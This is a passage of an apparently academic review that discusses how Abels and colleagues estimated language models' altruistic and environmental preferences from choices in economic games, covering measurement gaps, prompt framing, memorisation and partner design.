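Intermediate weights were harder to recover. When the instructions gave material payoffs a weight of 1/3 or 1/2, the average estimates from the games were nearly the same, at 0.471 and 0.484. For a model told to care only about the environment, the estimated environmental weight was 0.985 in the game with the shared loss but only 0.423 in the resource game.

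An instruction isn't a known reward, however, because the model may not follow it exactly. When an estimate differs from the target, either the method is wrong or the model isn't behaving as instructed. Abels and colleagues found that letting the preferences depart from their targets improved predictions of held-out choices, which suggests that the models were at least partly responsible for the differences. A simulated agent with exactly the target weights could help settle this. If the method recovered weights of 1/3 and 1/2 from that agent in the same games, the blurring would have to come from the language models or from a poor description of how they choose.

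When the models were given no profile, the preferences they showed depended heavily on how Abels and colleagues measured them. In 15 sets of simple choices, mostly about dividing money or paying for environmental benefits, all three models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own. In the games, their altruism was close to zero. Difficulty with planning ahead can't fully explain the gap, because the gap remained in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan.

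One possible explanation is that the models treated the partner as a program that can't benefit from money, because the instructions in each game disclosed that it followed a fixed rule. The profiles show that models will help this partner when told to care about it, but not that they would otherwise see it as someone who can benefit. An experimenter could test this by changing only whether the instructions call the partner a person or a program.

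### What the language model studies vary

Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios per game with different starting inequalities, returns and environmental stakes, so the same action was not always best for a given preference. They also varied the partner's rule, which let them see how models respond to partners who copy them, punish them or ignore them. They did not test adaptive partners, whose behaviour the model would have to predict without knowing the rule.

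They gave the models the record of earlier rounds in every game and did not compare different kinds of feedback. Their behavioural model has no learning rule, since it assumes that preferences and decision errors stay the same throughout a game. This simplification is reasonable when a game lasts at most five rounds and the model playing it already knows the payoffs and the partner's rule. It would be riskier in a longer game with hidden rules, where early choices might reflect ignorance of those rules.

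A more serious gap is that each game had only one description and each profile only one set of instructions, as Abels and colleagues acknowledge. They cite research in which language models' choices changed with the order of the options and the way the task was presented. A low altruism estimate might therefore depend on how the game was described. A model fitted in one game predicts choices in another, which is good evidence that the estimates aren't specific to a single payoff rule. But presenting all three tasks as games could still have influenced choices in the same way across all of them.

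The models' training data probably also included these games, since all three are well known. In the public goods game, contributing always reduced the model's own payoff for the round, so a model that had memorised the textbook answer could look selfish. Memorisation is less likely to explain the results of the other two games, where estimated altruism was also near zero but the best selfish choice depends on the scenario. It would be useful to add a public goods game with m above 1, because a model that repeated the usual answer would then give nothing and lose money. A version with the same payoffs and an unfamiliar story would also help.

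Simpler tasks avoid some of these problems. Abels and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Cook and colleagues, who estimated language models' dislike of inequality from choices about dividing money with a passive recipient. Because the recipient can't respond, a model has no strategic reason to be generous and gets no feedback to learn from. But such tasks are also standard in economics, and a model may have learned from its training text that an even split is the expected answer. The results of Abels and colleagues suggest that generosity in these tasks poorly predicts what the same model will do in a game.

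*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) objects that most game studies measure cooperation between only two or a few agents, and examines whether agents will accept a personal loss for the good of a larger group. This is a closer test of altruism, provided that the agents can't expect to recover the loss later through reputation or other agents' cooperation. If they can, the observer faces the same ambiguity as with the self-interested programs that learned to cooperate.
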